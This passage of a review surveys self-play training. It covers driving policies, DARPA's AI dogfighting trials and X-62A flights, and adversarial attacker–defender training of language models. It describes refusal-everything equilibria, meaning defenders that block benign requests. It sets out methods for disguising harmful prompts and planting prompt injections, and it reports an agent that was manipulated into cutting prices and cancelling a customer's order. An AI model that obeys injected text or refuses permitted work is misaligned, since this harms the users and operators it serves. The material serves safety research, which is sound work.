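Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, had already trained policies through self-play while keeping them close to a model that imitates human drivers. Their policies behaved more like people and coordinated better with recorded traffic, but the simulator was slow and training covered only 200 scenes. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a much larger model of human driving as its reference.

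Cornelisse and colleagues asked how little human data would be enough. They gave the policy one point for reaching its destination and subtracted one for a collision or for leaving the road. These rewards don't prevent it from driving backwards or on the wrong side. They trained a model to imitate a small sample of human driving, then trained the policy through about 63 years of simulated self-play, penalizing it for departing from the imitation model.

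This penalty measures the gap in the opposite direction from the Diplodocus penalty. It averages log(τ/π) over the actions people take, so it is large when the policy rarely does what people often do, whereas the Diplodocus penalty is large when the policy often does what people rarely do.

The table shows how often things went wrong in 10,000 new nine-second scenes. In the last three columns, the policy controlled one car and the other cars replayed recorded human movements.

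| Human data | Collisions among copies | Collisions with recorded traffic | At-fault collisions with recorded traffic | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two thirds. An imitation program trained on 52 days of human driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, more than twice the policy's rate. But the policy also left the road more than twice as often as one trained without human data. The rates of at-fault collisions and leaving the road, in the last two columns, add up to 2.7% without human data and 2.1% with half an hour of it, a smaller improvement than the collision figures alone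 suggest. With only ten minutes of human data, the policy had more collisions overall than with none.

Other recent papers disagree about how much self-play itself contributes. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies for 100 billion steps and found that more self-play did not close the gap between their performance among copies of themselves and in formula-driven traffic. It credits Gigaflow's randomised rewards with solving that problem. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy that controlled up to ten other cars besides its own during training performed about as well as one that controlled a single car, despite training for twice as many updates. *SHRED* (2026) still uses self-play without human driving data, but gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards and ways of moving because Gigaflow made them all move like vehicles.

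### What simulation leaves untested

None of these driving tests includes people who can respond to the policy. Recorded drivers don't brake in response to what the policy does, so a real driver might have prevented some of the collisions. The recordings also can't show whether the policy would confuse other drivers or make them swerve. Over time, pedestrians may learn that a certain car always stops and step out in front of it more often, which would put the policy in situations that its tests didn't contain.

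The simulators also give most policies the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, whereas a real car has to work these out from its sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added some noise and hidden objects, but they acknowledge that their work largely leaves out perception and that claims about real roads would need further evidence. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies that drive from images and reports that their skills carry over to real-world observations after some adaptation. This partly addresses the missing perception, but benchmark recordings still can't react to the car.

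None of the three benchmarks trains an opponent to make the policy fail, which is how researchers tested KataGo and the simulated wrestlers. Such a test on the road would also need a different standard, because no policy can guarantee safety against a driver determined to hit it, and one that always gives way to avoid a crash lets pushy drivers take advantage of it. Someone would have to decide which kinds of bad driving a policy should be able to handle before an auditor could measure its worst case.

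Ordinary reliability is easier to define but slow to establish. If a car drives *n* kilometres without a crash, and crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the car crashes no more than once in 829,000 kilometres would take about 2.5 million crash-free kilometres on real roads. Simulated kilometres can't replace these unless the simulated road users behave enough like real ones, and self-play among copies doesn't test whether they do.

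## Air combat: competitive training in a weapon system

A fighter aircraft must beat an opponent who is trying to anticipate it, while staying safe and controllable for its own side. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has moved learned policies from simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft) to a real F-16. Researchers have published many details of the simulated training, but officials have said much less about the policies that flew the aircraft.

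### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether a program could learn to dogfight. Eight teams entered, including small companies, a university institute and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. DeMay, White and colleagues ran the competition at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022).

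Two programs fought each other in simulated F-16s, each adjusting its aircraft's controls 50 times a second. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), an aircraft lost health whenever it was inside a 2°-wide cone extending from 500 to 3,000 feet in front of its opponent's nose. The simulation used this rule instead of modelling bullets. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, which is 1 at 500 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight still undecided after five minutes was a draw.

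APL built practice opponents for the teams, ranging from one that flew straight and level to one that learned entirely through self-play. The self-play program trained against saved versions of itself, facing the stronger ones more often.

Pope and colleagues built Lockheed Martin's entry, which had three specialised policies and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. It first trained against easy scripted opponents. Later it also faced its own earlier versions, its component policies and imitations of rival teams' programs. It trained against thirty opponents in addition to self-play, and faced the hardest ones most often. This was population training, like AlphaStar's league but much smaller.

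Some other entries used hand-written rules. DeMay and colleagues don't explain how the winner, a small company named Heron Systems, trained its program, so we can't tell from their account whether self-play produced the winning tactics.

In the August 2020 final, Heron's program beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course. Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of that course 5–0.

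The simulation gave the programs important advantages. They received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues list this "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features of the trials. Banger's virtual-reality headset displayed similar information, but he had to read it and react. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined speed of 1,200 miles an hour go from 3,000 to 500 feet apart in about 1.4 seconds, during which a program could correct its aim about 70 times.

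Banger lost the early fights quickly. In the fifth, he survived the first passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, but still lost. He had little chance to find a repeatable weakness in only five fights.

### Why the programs attacked head-on

Heron's program won largely through accurate gun attacks from the front, as the two aircraft flew towards each other. Pilots' training rules forbid such attacks because the aircraft could collide. In the simulation, a shot from the front did as much damage as one from behind at the same distance. Pope and colleagues list only two ways for an aircraft to lose all its health, gunfire and flying too low, so a collision apparently did no damage. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the simulator program had not yet trained on the rules that keep pilots safe.

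Lockheed Martin's rewards show in more detail how this behaviour could develop. Two angles describe the positions of the aircraft: how far the program's nose points away from the opponent, and how far the program is from being directly behind the opponent's tail. One of the three specialised policies, called "control zone", received a reward that depended on both angles. For the two "shooter" policies, the corresponding term depended only on where the program's own nose pointed. The formulas give these values:

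| Position | Control-zone policy | Shooter policies |
|---|---|---|
| Directly behind the opponent, nose on target | 1 | 0 |
| Head-on, nose on target | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent directly behind | −1 | −1 |

This term can be at most zero for a shooter, so attacking head-on was as good as attacking from behind. All three policies also gained points for having the opponent in their gun cone and lost points when the opponent's gun pointed at them. A head-on attack therefore helped the program only if it aimed sooner or more accurately than its opponent. Pope and colleagues report that the shooter policies "learn to attack from all sides, including head on".

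The simulation allowed these attacks, just as the hide-and-seek simulation allowed surfing. They were easier to foresee than surfing, because anyone who read the damage rule could see that it ignored the direction of the attack. A real enemy wouldn't have to follow training rules either, so the tactic might be useful in combat. But it succeeded in the trials because the agent had exact information about its opponent and there was no penalty for colliding.

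### The same network on different hardware

Lockheed Martin's team also found that the same network could behave differently on different graphics chips. Given identical inputs, its outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. At 50 decisions a second, these differences accumulated until the aircraft followed a different path, and some wins became losses.

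The team fixed this by truncating the network's inputs to six decimal places and its outputs to two, and training the policies that way. The problem matters for audits because, in a fast physical system, running a copy of a policy can give the wrong forecast even if the copy has the same weights.

The team chose its final version by testing candidates in 300 fights against three opponents, two of which were the shooter policies. The chosen version won 191 and lost 57. It was better than its own components overall but still lost to them in 42 of 200 fights. The conservative shooter did better against aggressive programs than defensive ones, while the aggressive shooter did slightly better against defensive ones.

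### From the simulator to the X-62A

The trials were a preliminary stage of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which aims to increase pilots' trust in combat automation. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in December 2022 developers loaded their software into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for flight tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Fox Business' *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight* notes that the Air Force previously prohibited machine learning from controlling aircraft because of the risk.

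The X-62A had made 21 test flights by September 2023. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the team reprogrammed the learned policies almost daily during three periods of testing. The Air Force has said it can retrain policies quickly in simulation. The team also changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, but that count doesn't show how much the policies changed, because a neural network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights.

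In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. MeriTalk reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Officials didn't disclose who won.

The X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch off the AI, and the Air Force said they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software and none had needed a pilot to intervene, the true intervention rate could plausibly have been as high as 13% per flight. The frequent software changes weaken the evidence further, because success with one version doesn't establish how the next will behave.

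Flights continued in 2024, when Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in an AI-controlled F-16 as it pursued a piloted jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

The official accounts of these flights call the policies machine-learning agents but don't specify whether their opponents in training were also learning. Competitive training is a reasonable guess, because the programme grew out of the trials, but it isn't documented for the policies that flew.

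### Limits around a learned policy

A designer can discourage dangerous behaviour with a penalty in training, or block it during flight with a separate rule. Lockheed Martin's program, which flew in simulation, had a penalty in its reward of up to 4 points for flying too low, which rose steeply at around 1,300 feet. One early version still lost 7 of its 300 test fights by dropping below the 1,000-foot limit. The version that the team entered in the competition never did so in its 300 fights, but that doesn't guarantee that it never would.

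A separate rule can override the policy whenever its command would break a set limit. An auditor can then check the rule without predicting the policy. This makes the worst case more predictable for the quantities the rule covers, such as height or distance from another aircraft, provided the sensors work and the aircraft can still recover in time. It doesn't make the policy's tactics easier to predict.

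In April 2026, the Air Force Test Pilot School tested rules of this kind on the X-62A. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a school release on EIN Presswire, describes "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. The release doesn't give the limits or report how often the aircraft triggered the rules.

Adding such a rule after training can also reduce performance. In Kujur's poker experiments, learned policies lost much more when an adversary removed some of their legal actions. An aircraft policy that relies on steep dives may similarly do badly once a rule blocks them. Training with the rule in place could help, but the aircraft would still have fewer manoeuvres available.

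### Flights in 2026

The same series of flights included a test of live sensor data. Earlier tests had typically used simulated data about the target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent used an infrared sensor to track a T-38 jet and steered the X-62A into position to intercept it. It did this 27 times in eight flights. The flights addressed one of the main unrealistic features of the 2020 trials, but positioning an aircraft to intercept another is easier than winning a dogfight.

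The company created the agents with a system called "Supermassive", which it credits with speeding up development. Its statement doesn't mention self-play or any other competitive training. The Test Pilot School installed a second agent, from an outside supplier, on the X-62A that month, but the school's release doesn't describe that agent's training either.

Another programme, VENOM, equips standard F-16s to fly with AI. DARPA reports that VENOM's 2026 flights used automated flight controls and sensors without changes to the jet's core software. VENOM began under Air Combat Evolution, but DARPA's announcement focuses on equipping the aircraft rather than on training methods. The use of competitive training in each of the three 2026 projects is therefore an assumption.

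### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense sets its policy for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. The version in force since January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a person doesn't have to approve every shot.

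The directive also requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and retesting after later changes. A weapon must keep its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. For a learned policy, these requirements concern both transfer predictability, because the battlefield will differ from the tests, and worst-case predictability, because the enemy will look for weaknesses.

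According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits on development. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text appears to have been publicly announced by early October.

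NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised targeting doctrine in which AI would start actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions. Whether monitoring gives people enough control depends partly on how much time they have. In a head-on pass lasting 1.4 seconds, a supervisor could hardly assess the program's choice and reverse it, so people would have to make the important decisions earlier.

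### Predictable to the commander but not the enemy

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of predictability and understandability in military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes between technical and operational predictability. Technical predictability is whether a system performs as consistently as it did in testing, and operational predictability is whether people can anticipate what it will do in the field. A technically predictable system can still surprise its operators, because situations arise on a battlefield that nobody specified in advance.

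Understandability is how well people can grasp how and why a system acts as it does. It depends on the person as well as the system, so an explanation that helps an engineer may be useless to a pilot in flight. Holland Michel also asks how much predictability and understandability each use requires, and how anyone could verify that a system has enough of both. The answers may be very different for an unarmed test flight with a safety pilot aboard and an armed aircraft without one.

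An enemy who can predict an aircraft's next turn can aim ahead of it or set a trap. Randomising between good manoeuvres offers some protection, as it does in poker. The commander needs to know where the aircraft may fly, what it may attack and when it will stop, but usually not whether it will turn left or right. In principle, a policy could stay within firm limits on all three while keeping its manoeuvres unpredictable.

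The separation is harder to maintain in practice. A human wingman flying close by needs to know which way the aircraft will turn. An enemy who learns the limits can also exploit them. If an aircraft always breaks away at a certain distance, an opponent can fly straight at it and force it to turn. Keeping the limits secret reduces this risk but makes outside checks harder.

Testing creates a similar conflict. An auditor can train an adversary against a frozen copy of the policy, as researchers did with KataGo, but so can an enemy who obtains a copy. Frequent updates would make a stolen copy less useful, though each update could introduce new faults and would need more testing. The official accounts of the X-62A and VENOM flights don't mention any test against an adversary trained specifically to defeat the policy that flew.

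## Language models trained to attack and defend

An attacker can make a language model misbehave with text alone. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as help with writing malware, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. Developers usually collect attacks that worked and train the next model to resist them, but that model may resist only those attacks. Several research teams instead train an attacker and a defender against each other, so that the attacks change as the defence improves.

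### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one language model to play both roles. Each round has five steps:

1. The program draws a prompt from a set of 26,000. Half are harmful, and the other half resemble harmful prompts but are benign.
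2. The model, under instructions to attack, rewrites the prompt. It disguises a harmful request or makes a benign one look suspicious, while keeping the original intent.
3. The same model, under instructions to defend, replies to the rewritten prompt. In both roles it first writes out some private reasoning, which the other role doesn't see.
4. A judge, meaning a model or person whose verdict sets the reward, labels the exchange. Here the judge is a separate model, WildGuard. It decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
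5. Training updates the shared weights using the rewards of both roles.

Half of the prompts skip the second step, so the defender also practises on plain requests.

The defender's reward has one part for harmlessness and another for refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones. The attacker receives the opposite. If each part is worth one point, the defender's rewards are:

| Prompt | Reply | Harmlessness | Right choice to refuse or answer | Total |
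|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Both roles also earn a reward for following the required format, and the attacker earns one for keeping the prompt's original intent.

### A theorem about safe replies

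Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this game. An unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0, and any other safe reply earns between 0 and 1. The theorem states that if the attacker and defender are in a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
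2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average reward in equilibrium is also −1.
3. The defender could get 0 by refusing everything. It would therefore gain by changing its policy, so the two were not in equilibrium.

The proof assumes a fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. When replies vary, it shows only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0. Suppose a defender answers some prompt well 70% of the time, for 1 point, and harmfully 30% of the time, for −1, so that its average is 0.4. An attacker that can hold the defender to 0 with other prompts has no reason to send this one, so the two can be in equilibrium even though the defender would still answer this prompt harmfully 30% of the time.

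*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must choose a best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Refusing never scores below 0, so an unsafe reply can't be a best reply.

Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge this about theirs. Researchers could calculate how close the poker program Cepheus had come to equilibrium, but neither paper gives such a figure for its language models. "Safe" also means only that the judge labels the reply safe.

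The assumption that refusal always scores 0 also conflicts with Self-RedTeam's actual rewards, which penalise refusing a benign prompt. Liu and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies if the duty to answer benign prompts is treated as a restriction on the allowed defender policies. But that restriction would exclude the always-refusing defender on which the proof relies. The proof would instead have to fall back on a defender that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers benign ones, which is what the training is meant to produce.

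### Results of Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues tested the method on several small open models. Disguised harmful prompts from the WildJailBreak collection originally succeeded 74% of the time against the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5. Training the defender on a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 51%, and self-play reduced it to 37%. The paper's headline safety improvement of up to 95% comes from plain harmful prompts, most of which the original model already refused. On one set, Llama 3.1's rate of harmful replies fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

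Attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation remained effective. Their success rate against the 14-billion-weight model fell only from 76% to 66%.

Self-play on its own also made the model worse at ordinary conversation, and its win rate against GPT-4o on a standard test fell from 37% to 21%. None of the judge's three labels measures how good an answer is, so the rewards did little to keep the model's answers useful. Adding training on ordinary replies brought the win rate back up to 38%. The self-play result of 37% on WildJailBreak comes from the model trained with this mix.

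Self-play produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a frozen defender. The attacker trained against a frozen defender had mode collapse, with 86% of its attacks using a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

### Always refusing can be an equilibrium too

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem also covers a useless defender. A defender that refuses everything is in equilibrium with an attacker that sends only prompts for which no reply earns the defender more than 0. The defender can't gain by answering, and the attacker can't gain by changing its prompts, because this defender gets 0 on every prompt.

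An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and helps with everything else, is also in equilibrium with the same attacker and gets the same score of 0, because the attacker never sends the prompts on which the two defenders differ. Unlike in poker, it matters which equilibrium the training reaches, because only one of these defenders is useful to an ordinary user.

This equilibrium depends on the attacker continuing to send only such prompts. If the defender always refuses, the attacker gets the same reward for every prompt, so it loses nothing by sending benign ones. The defender could then gain by answering them. La Malfa and colleagues therefore consider only attackers that stay close to a reference policy, which mostly sends prompts that the defender gains nothing by answering.

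Self-RedTeam's training doesn't meet this condition. Half of its prompts start out benign, the attacker earns a reward for keeping them benign, and the defender loses points for refusing them. The result shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful model, but it doesn't predict that a model trained with Self-RedTeam will refuse everything. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the trained Qwen models answered at least 96% of benign prompts that looked harmful. One variant, a Llama model trained without private reasoning, answered only 53%.

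### Do the two roles interfere?

La Malfa and colleagues also object to using the same weights for both roles. Write **d** for the direction in which changing the weights improves the defender fastest, and **a** for the corresponding direction for the attacker. If training takes a small step of size η along **d**, the attacker's expected reward against an unchanged defender changes by about

η · (**a** · **d**)

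The dot product **a** · **d** is positive if the two directions are broadly similar, negative if they are broadly opposite and zero if they are perpendicular. With separate weights, a step that improves the defender leaves the attacker unchanged.

La Malfa and colleagues conclude from this coupling that the updates conflict and that the model ends up in a "stagnant middle ground", where attacks no longer put pressure on the defender. But the formula describes one small step, and they don't establish whether the product is negative. If it is positive, practice in one role helps the other.

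Both roles can still improve when the product is negative. For example, a model with only two weights might have **d** = (1, 0) and **a** = (−0.5, 1). The product is −0.5, so each role's update harms the other. The combined update is (0.5, 1). Per unit of step size, it improves the defender by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the attacker by −0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 0.75. Separate updates would have improved them by 1 and 1.25, so sharing weights slows both roles down but doesn't stop either from learning. The updates cancel completely only if **a** is exactly the opposite of **d**. A collapse is therefore possible, but the argument doesn't prove that one will happen.

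La Malfa and colleagues also examine how each outcome changes the model. When the defender resists an attack, training makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. They interpret this as the model learning to avoid prompts it already handles. However, an attacker with its own weights would also abandon attacks that fail, and this pushes it to look for better ones.

### Separate adapters

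To fix this, they freeze the original model and train two adapters (small sets of extra weights), one to attack and one to defend. The largest version adds about 250 million weights to a model of 14 billion. The table shows how often disguised harmful prompts from four test sets succeeded. In each pair, the first figure is for Self-RedTeam's shared weights and the second is for separate adapters.

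| Size of Qwen2.5 model | WildGuardTest | WildJailBreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 23% / 12% | 89% / 72% | 60% / 32% | 16% / 9% |
| 7 billion | 18% / 17% | 73% / 76% | 42% / 38% | 16% / 16% |
| 14 billion | 12% / 13% | 66% / 71% | 47% / 45% | 6% / 9% |

The adapters did much better than shared weights in the smallest model, but shared weights did better on three of the four sets in the largest, so the abstract's claim of "consistent improvements" over shared-weight self-play doesn't hold at that size. A larger network may have more capacity to keep the roles separate, or the adapters may be too small for it. Some adapter training runs also broke down and produced nonsense.

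There is better evidence that sharing weights weakens the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues gave attackers 100 harmful requests to disguise and tested the disguised requests on the original Qwen model. With 3 billion weights, the shared-weight attacker succeeded 18% of the time and the separate one 35%. With 7 billion, the figures were 9% and 24%. But the two methods produced about equally robust defenders at 7 billion weights, so training against a stronger attacker didn't clearly improve the defence.

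The comparison also changes two things at once. Self-RedTeam trains all the weights and shares them between both roles, whereas the new method trains a small number of weights separately for each role. Comparing one shared adapter with two separate ones would isolate the effect of sharing.

### Separate models

MAGIC uses two complete models and trains them in turn. An ordinary chat model often refused to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first trained the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies. As in Self-RedTeam, the safety rewards are zero-sum.

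For the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, MAGIC reduced the success rate of WildGuardTest's disguised prompts from 36.5% to 2.3%, compared with 25.5% for Self-RedTeam. But the judge that scored this test had also supplied MAGIC's training rewards, while Self-RedTeam had trained with a different judge. When GPT-4o judged the results of five automated attack methods, MAGIC still did better than Self-RedTeam against each, but by only 4 to 12 percentage points.

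MAGIC remained vulnerable to persistent attackers. In a test of multi-turn attacks, 43% of individual attacks succeeded, but at least one of ten strategies worked for 85% of the harmful requests. An average success rate can therefore greatly understate the chance that someone who keeps trying will succeed.

Wen and colleagues also trained a defender against a frozen attacker. On WildJailBreak, 13% of attacks succeeded against this defender, compared with 20% for the full method, which also trains the attacker. In another test, however, it answered 81% of benign prompts, compared with 94.5% for the full method. On these tests, training the attacker as well seems to have reduced needless refusals but not successful attacks. Liu and colleagues, however, found that self-play reduced successful attacks compared with training on a fixed set.

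These percentages are hard to compare between papers. For the original 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 86% on WildJailBreak, La Malfa and colleagues report 90%, and Wen and colleagues report 70%. Differences in judges and test settings probably explain much of the gap.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGame, which also uses two models but trains both at the same time. The paper rejects zero-sum rewards because they make the attacker's task too easy. An attacker that wins whenever the defender does badly can win by making it produce gibberish, which is neither a proper refusal nor a useful answer. In the table of Self-RedTeam's rewards, gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt would fall in the second row, so provoking it instead of a refusal would gain the attacker two points.

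AdvGame gives the attacker a more specific goal. The attacker earns a reward when the original prompt is harmful and the defender complies, or when it is benign and the defender deflects. Gibberish achieves neither, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of prompt for the other. The judge also compares two replies instead of scoring each one, because language models are better at choosing between answers than at giving consistent scores.

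Paulus and colleagues also oppose sharing weights between attacker and defender, arguing that a model that can write harmful attacks can't be a safe defender. Self-RedTeam's models became safer while continuing to write attacks, but someone who could reproduce the attacker's instructions might still get them to write attacks. Paulus and colleagues report that AdvGame's defender became noticeably harder to attack and remained at least as useful as the original model.

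### OpenAI's GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger application of the idea. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker mainly for prompt injections. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models. The training loop works as follows:

1. The program picks a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and one of several defender models.
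2. It gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data, and a place to insert the attack, such as a single search result.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, sees the results and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. These earn nothing.
5. The defender carries out its task with the final attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task. Training then updates both.

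The defender has to complete its task, so it would earn little reward by refusing everything. In AdvGame, as in most such setups, the attacker's and defender's rewards are not exact opposites.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore adopted a form of population training, using many defenders with different weaknesses to encourage the attacker to probe each one. In one run with nine frozen defenders, attacks developed for one didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its target. But the paper describes the single-defender runs only briefly, so it is hard to judge how much the additional defenders helped. In Liu and colleagues' smaller experiment, one defender that kept learning had been enough to keep the attacks varied.

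A separate test found little sign of the cycling that can occur in self-play. Later versions of an attacker were better against almost every version of the defender, including the early ones.

GPT-Red also worked outside its training tasks. In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in more cases than human testers had. It also manipulated an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting an item's price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

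### Testing GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Models since GPT-5.2 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. In a new exercise based on the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time on average. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, after OpenAI corrected one grading error.

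Other tests used attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of GPT-5.6's training. One set contained the more successful half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks, while training had used only the weaker half. Other sets came from separate sources of tasks or from software work, which this training had left out entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks, depending on the set. These figures are lower than in the competition exercise partly because OpenAI selected some of the attacks for their strength. Errors in the labels and grading also make a perfect score impossible on some tests.

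OpenAI made all these measurements itself, and the paper doesn't report any outside check of them. GPT-Red generated the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on, and was also the attacker in the exercise with the 4% result. It could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 by trying out drafts, but GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise the kinds of attack it tends to generate. The human-written attacks avoid this problem, but they date from before GPT-5.6, so their writers couldn't adapt them to its defences.

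GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The exercise is therefore similar to testing a retrained KataGo against the adversary it had already learned to beat. KataGo later lost to newly trained adversaries. The corresponding test would freeze GPT-5.6, train new attackers against it and measure how much computation they needed to succeed. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

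## Language models that set and mark their own exercises

GPT-Red earns its reward by making another model fail. In a related kind of self-play, a proposer writes exercises for a solver and earns its reward when the solver succeeds only some of the time. The aim is to make a language model better at reasoning without anyone having to write the exercises. One round has five steps:

1. The proposer writes an exercise.
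2. The solver tries it several times.
3. A marker decides which answers are correct.
4. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one if the exercise was neither trivial nor impossible.
5. Training updates both roles, and the next round starts.

The rules of chess determine who won, but when a language model sets its own exercises, its answers still need to be marked. The marks can come from running code, a vote among the solver's own answers or the model's own judgement.

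### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model with shared weights for both roles, as Self-RedTeam does. Each exercise involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the three types of exercise could look like this:

| Type | The solver sees | The solver must supply |
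|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 3 | The output, 7 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 7 | An input that gives 7 |
| Induction | A description and the pairs 1→3 and 2→5 | A program that also works on hidden pairs, such as 10→21 |

The marker is a code executor, which runs the programs to work out the correct outputs and checks the solver's answers. It also rejects exercises whose programs crash, use certain risky software packages, or give different outputs when run twice. Two runs can't prove that a program is consistent. A program that gives one output 90% of the time and another 10% of the time would pass this check 82% of the time.

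The proposer gets no reward if the solver fails every attempt or succeeds in every attempt. Otherwise, its reward is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is therefore highest for exercises that the solver almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times.

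Training started from a single program that returns its input unchanged, and the model generated everything else. "Zero data" refers only to this stage, because the starting models had already learned from human text and code. The table shows average test scores for models with 7 billion weights. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained on human-written maths problems.

| Starting model | Further training | Code | Maths | Overall |
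|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 57,000 problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

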